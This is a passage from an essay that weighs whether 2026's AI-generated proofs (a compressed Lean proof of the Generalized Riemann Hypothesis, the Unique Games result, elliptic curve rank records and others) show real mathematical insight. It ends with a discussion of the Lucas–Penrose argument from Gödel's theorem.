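Alpöge's proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean. Five days later Luke Sernau, working with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, posted a rewritten version in about 76,000 lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) checked both versions and found that they prove identical statements.

A text that shrinks more than two-hundredfold in five days must have contained a lot of repetition and roundabout reasoning, so its original length is poor evidence that the proof consists of a vast number of separate calculations. The length is also poor evidence of the proof's depth, because the file had to include any established mathematics that Lean's library lacked.

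Compression is a limited sign of insight, though. An editor can shorten a Lean file by replacing written steps with a command that has the computer find them, which shifts the work to the computer without removing it. A shorter file also isn't always easier to follow. Sernau's group also produced a readable edition of about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one, and a person learning the proof would want the longer version.

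An explanation that a number theorist could give at a blackboard would count for more, but in November nobody had one. Rubinstein's guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proved outright. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Claude helped with the compression, which makes it likely that there is a reason to find. But the compression doesn't show that Claude had grasped that reason when it wrote the first version.

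### A strange code and an old technique

The best case for a new construction is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which was among OpenAI's October results. Imagine a map of towns, each of which needs one of a large number of colours. Every road has a rule that fixes the colour at one end once you know the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find, because you can try each colour for one town and follow the roads. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the task becomes hopeless once a few rules have to be broken. With enough colours, no efficient method can tell a map on which 99 per cent of the rules can hold from one on which at most 1 per cent can. (This assumes, as nearly all specialists do, that the class of problems called NP-hard has no efficient solutions.)

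Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), published in *The Mathocalypse* the messages she sent him on the night OpenAI released its proof. Arguments in this area usually translate each possible colour into a long string of symbols, called a code, so that a checker can catch most cheating by reading very few of the symbols. Specialists knew several codes that might work, but OpenAI's proof uses none of those she names. It uses a new code, constructed recursively, which she called "some alien craziness".

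Moshkovitz was well placed to recognise a familiar code under a new name, and she had little reason to flatter a machine that had found the proof before her, so her judgement is strong evidence of originality. But she also found the paper so badly written, with irrelevant citations and scattered claims, that she couldn't read it without AI help. She still suspects that a proof exists using a more natural code. If so, the machine's proof isn't the best one, but first proofs by people often aren't either.

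The year's records for elliptic curves are a different kind of achievement. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution in whole numbers is x = 3, y = 5. The straight line that touches the curve there meets it again at x = 1.29, y = 0.383, which is a solution in fractions, and repeating this step gives infinitely many more. This curve has rank 1, because a single starting solution generates all the others. A curve of rank 30 needs thirty independent starting solutions.

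Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* ("Number theory") reports that Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31, when the last human advance had taken 18 years. Bischoff, in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, says Claude beat the record in days. By November the record stood at 32 or more. But Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) traces the searches to a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The searches are the closest thing in the year's mathematics to Deep Blue, because people supplied the method and the machine pushed it further and faster than they had. Number theorists most want to know whether ranks can grow without limit, and that question is still open.

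Many results fall between search and insight. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the number of pairs of points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine calls the work innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Both descriptions can be right, because connecting distant ideas is part of what richness means, even if each idea is already known.

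The number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood thinks people had made little progress partly because they believed the conjecture was true. Speed helps indirectly, because a mathematician who spends two years looking for a counterexample to something everyone believes seriously risks their career, while a company can run an agent on the problem for an afternoon.

On the same day in late November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another old conjecture, that computing the permanent of an n × n table of numbers takes more additions and multiplications than any fixed power of n. The similar-looking determinant needs far fewer. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two lower bounds, which grow roughly like e^((log n)^(4/3)) and e^((log n)^(5/4)). The bounds differ, so the proofs are probably not copies of each other, which makes it harder to attribute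 such results to one lucky search. However, companies choose when to publish, and rivalry may explain the shared date better than mathematics does.

### Taste and the choice of problems

Mathematicians who accept that the proofs are correct often say that something is missing. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that the main purpose of academic mathematics is understanding rather than answers, partly for the practical reason that people who lack the relevant understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they ask the wrong questions. Terence Tao makes a related point in a lecture that McBurnett quotes. He wants mathematicians to care less about who proves something first and more about "proof digestion", which ends when a result has its right proof and not just its first one.

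De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and hold that an argument is a proof only if it is intelligible and gives people insight. This has the odd consequence that if number theorists come to understand the Riemann argument in 2028, it will become a proof without anyone changing a line. The definition also concerns what readers gain from an argument, so it doesn't address the objection from speed, which is about how the finder reached it. Srinivasa Ramanujan, for example, filled notebooks with formulas but hardly any proofs. Other people needed decades to see why the formulas were true, but nobody thinks he got them by fast calculation.

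A human advantage is more likely to lie in the choice of problems. Riemann, Erdős and Khot posed their questions long before any machine could attempt them, and people decided which ones to give to the models. None of the famous results of 2026 began with a machine-generated question that mathematicians came to care about. The August result on the zeta function is a small step in that direction, since Claude had to recognise that a failed attempt contained something worth writing up. Moshkovitz imagines a future that is heavenly for people with vision and creative ideas, which AI could help them check and carry out. That division of labour may not last, but it fits Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof fairly well.

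Mathematicians could also test whether the machine proofs contain ideas that people can use. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles did better on new ones. In a similar test, some mathematicians would study one of these proofs and then try related open problems, and their results would be compared with those of colleagues who hadn't read it. Something like this has already happened by accident with the unit-distance problem, where people substantially improved on the model's result within weeks.

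### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's theorem

If the philosopher John Lucas was right about Gödel's theorem, no program could have mathematical insight, however it worked. He published his argument in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It runs as follows:

1. Suppose a program F can prove exactly those truths of arithmetic that a human mathematician can.
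2. By Gödel's method, we can write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that in effect means "F does not prove G".
3. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove G. Then G is true, since that is just what it means.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, but F can't prove it, so the mathematician is not F after all. The same goes for any other program.

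The standard reply, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that step 4 claims too much. The mathematician has shown only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that as well. To assert G itself, you have to know that F is consistent. That may be easy for a short list of axioms, but a program that matched everything a mathematician can do would be so complicated that nobody could tell by inspection that it never contradicts itself. Mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves, and then correct the mistake.

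Penrose answered that mathematicians can at least be sure of their most secure, carefully checked beliefs. David Chalmers objected in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that certainty about one's own soundness leads to a contradiction whether or not one is a machine, so the contradiction can't show that people are not machines. That seems to me the weak point of the argument, even in its later form.

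The proofs of 2026 weaken the suggestion that great mathematics depends on seeing truths no program could reach. The Riemann hypothesis was the obvious candidate for such a truth, and it turned out to follow from Lean's ordinary rules. The proofs don't refute Lucas and Penrose, who never said that a computer would fail at any particular theorem. Anything Lean accepts is by definition provable in a formal system, and the Gödel sentence for Lean's own logic remains unprovable in that logic.

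Checking that proof also involved the step on which the argument depends. Some people worried that Lean's logic might contain a flaw that would let a false proof pass. Two of the checkers therefore come with a proof that they can never accept a false theorem, but the Lean and Mathlib communities note that this guarantee is relative to set theory. Set theory can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so a guarantee for it would have to come from a stronger system. Mathematicians trust set theory because it is plausible and has held up for a century, and a program can rely on it for the same reasons.
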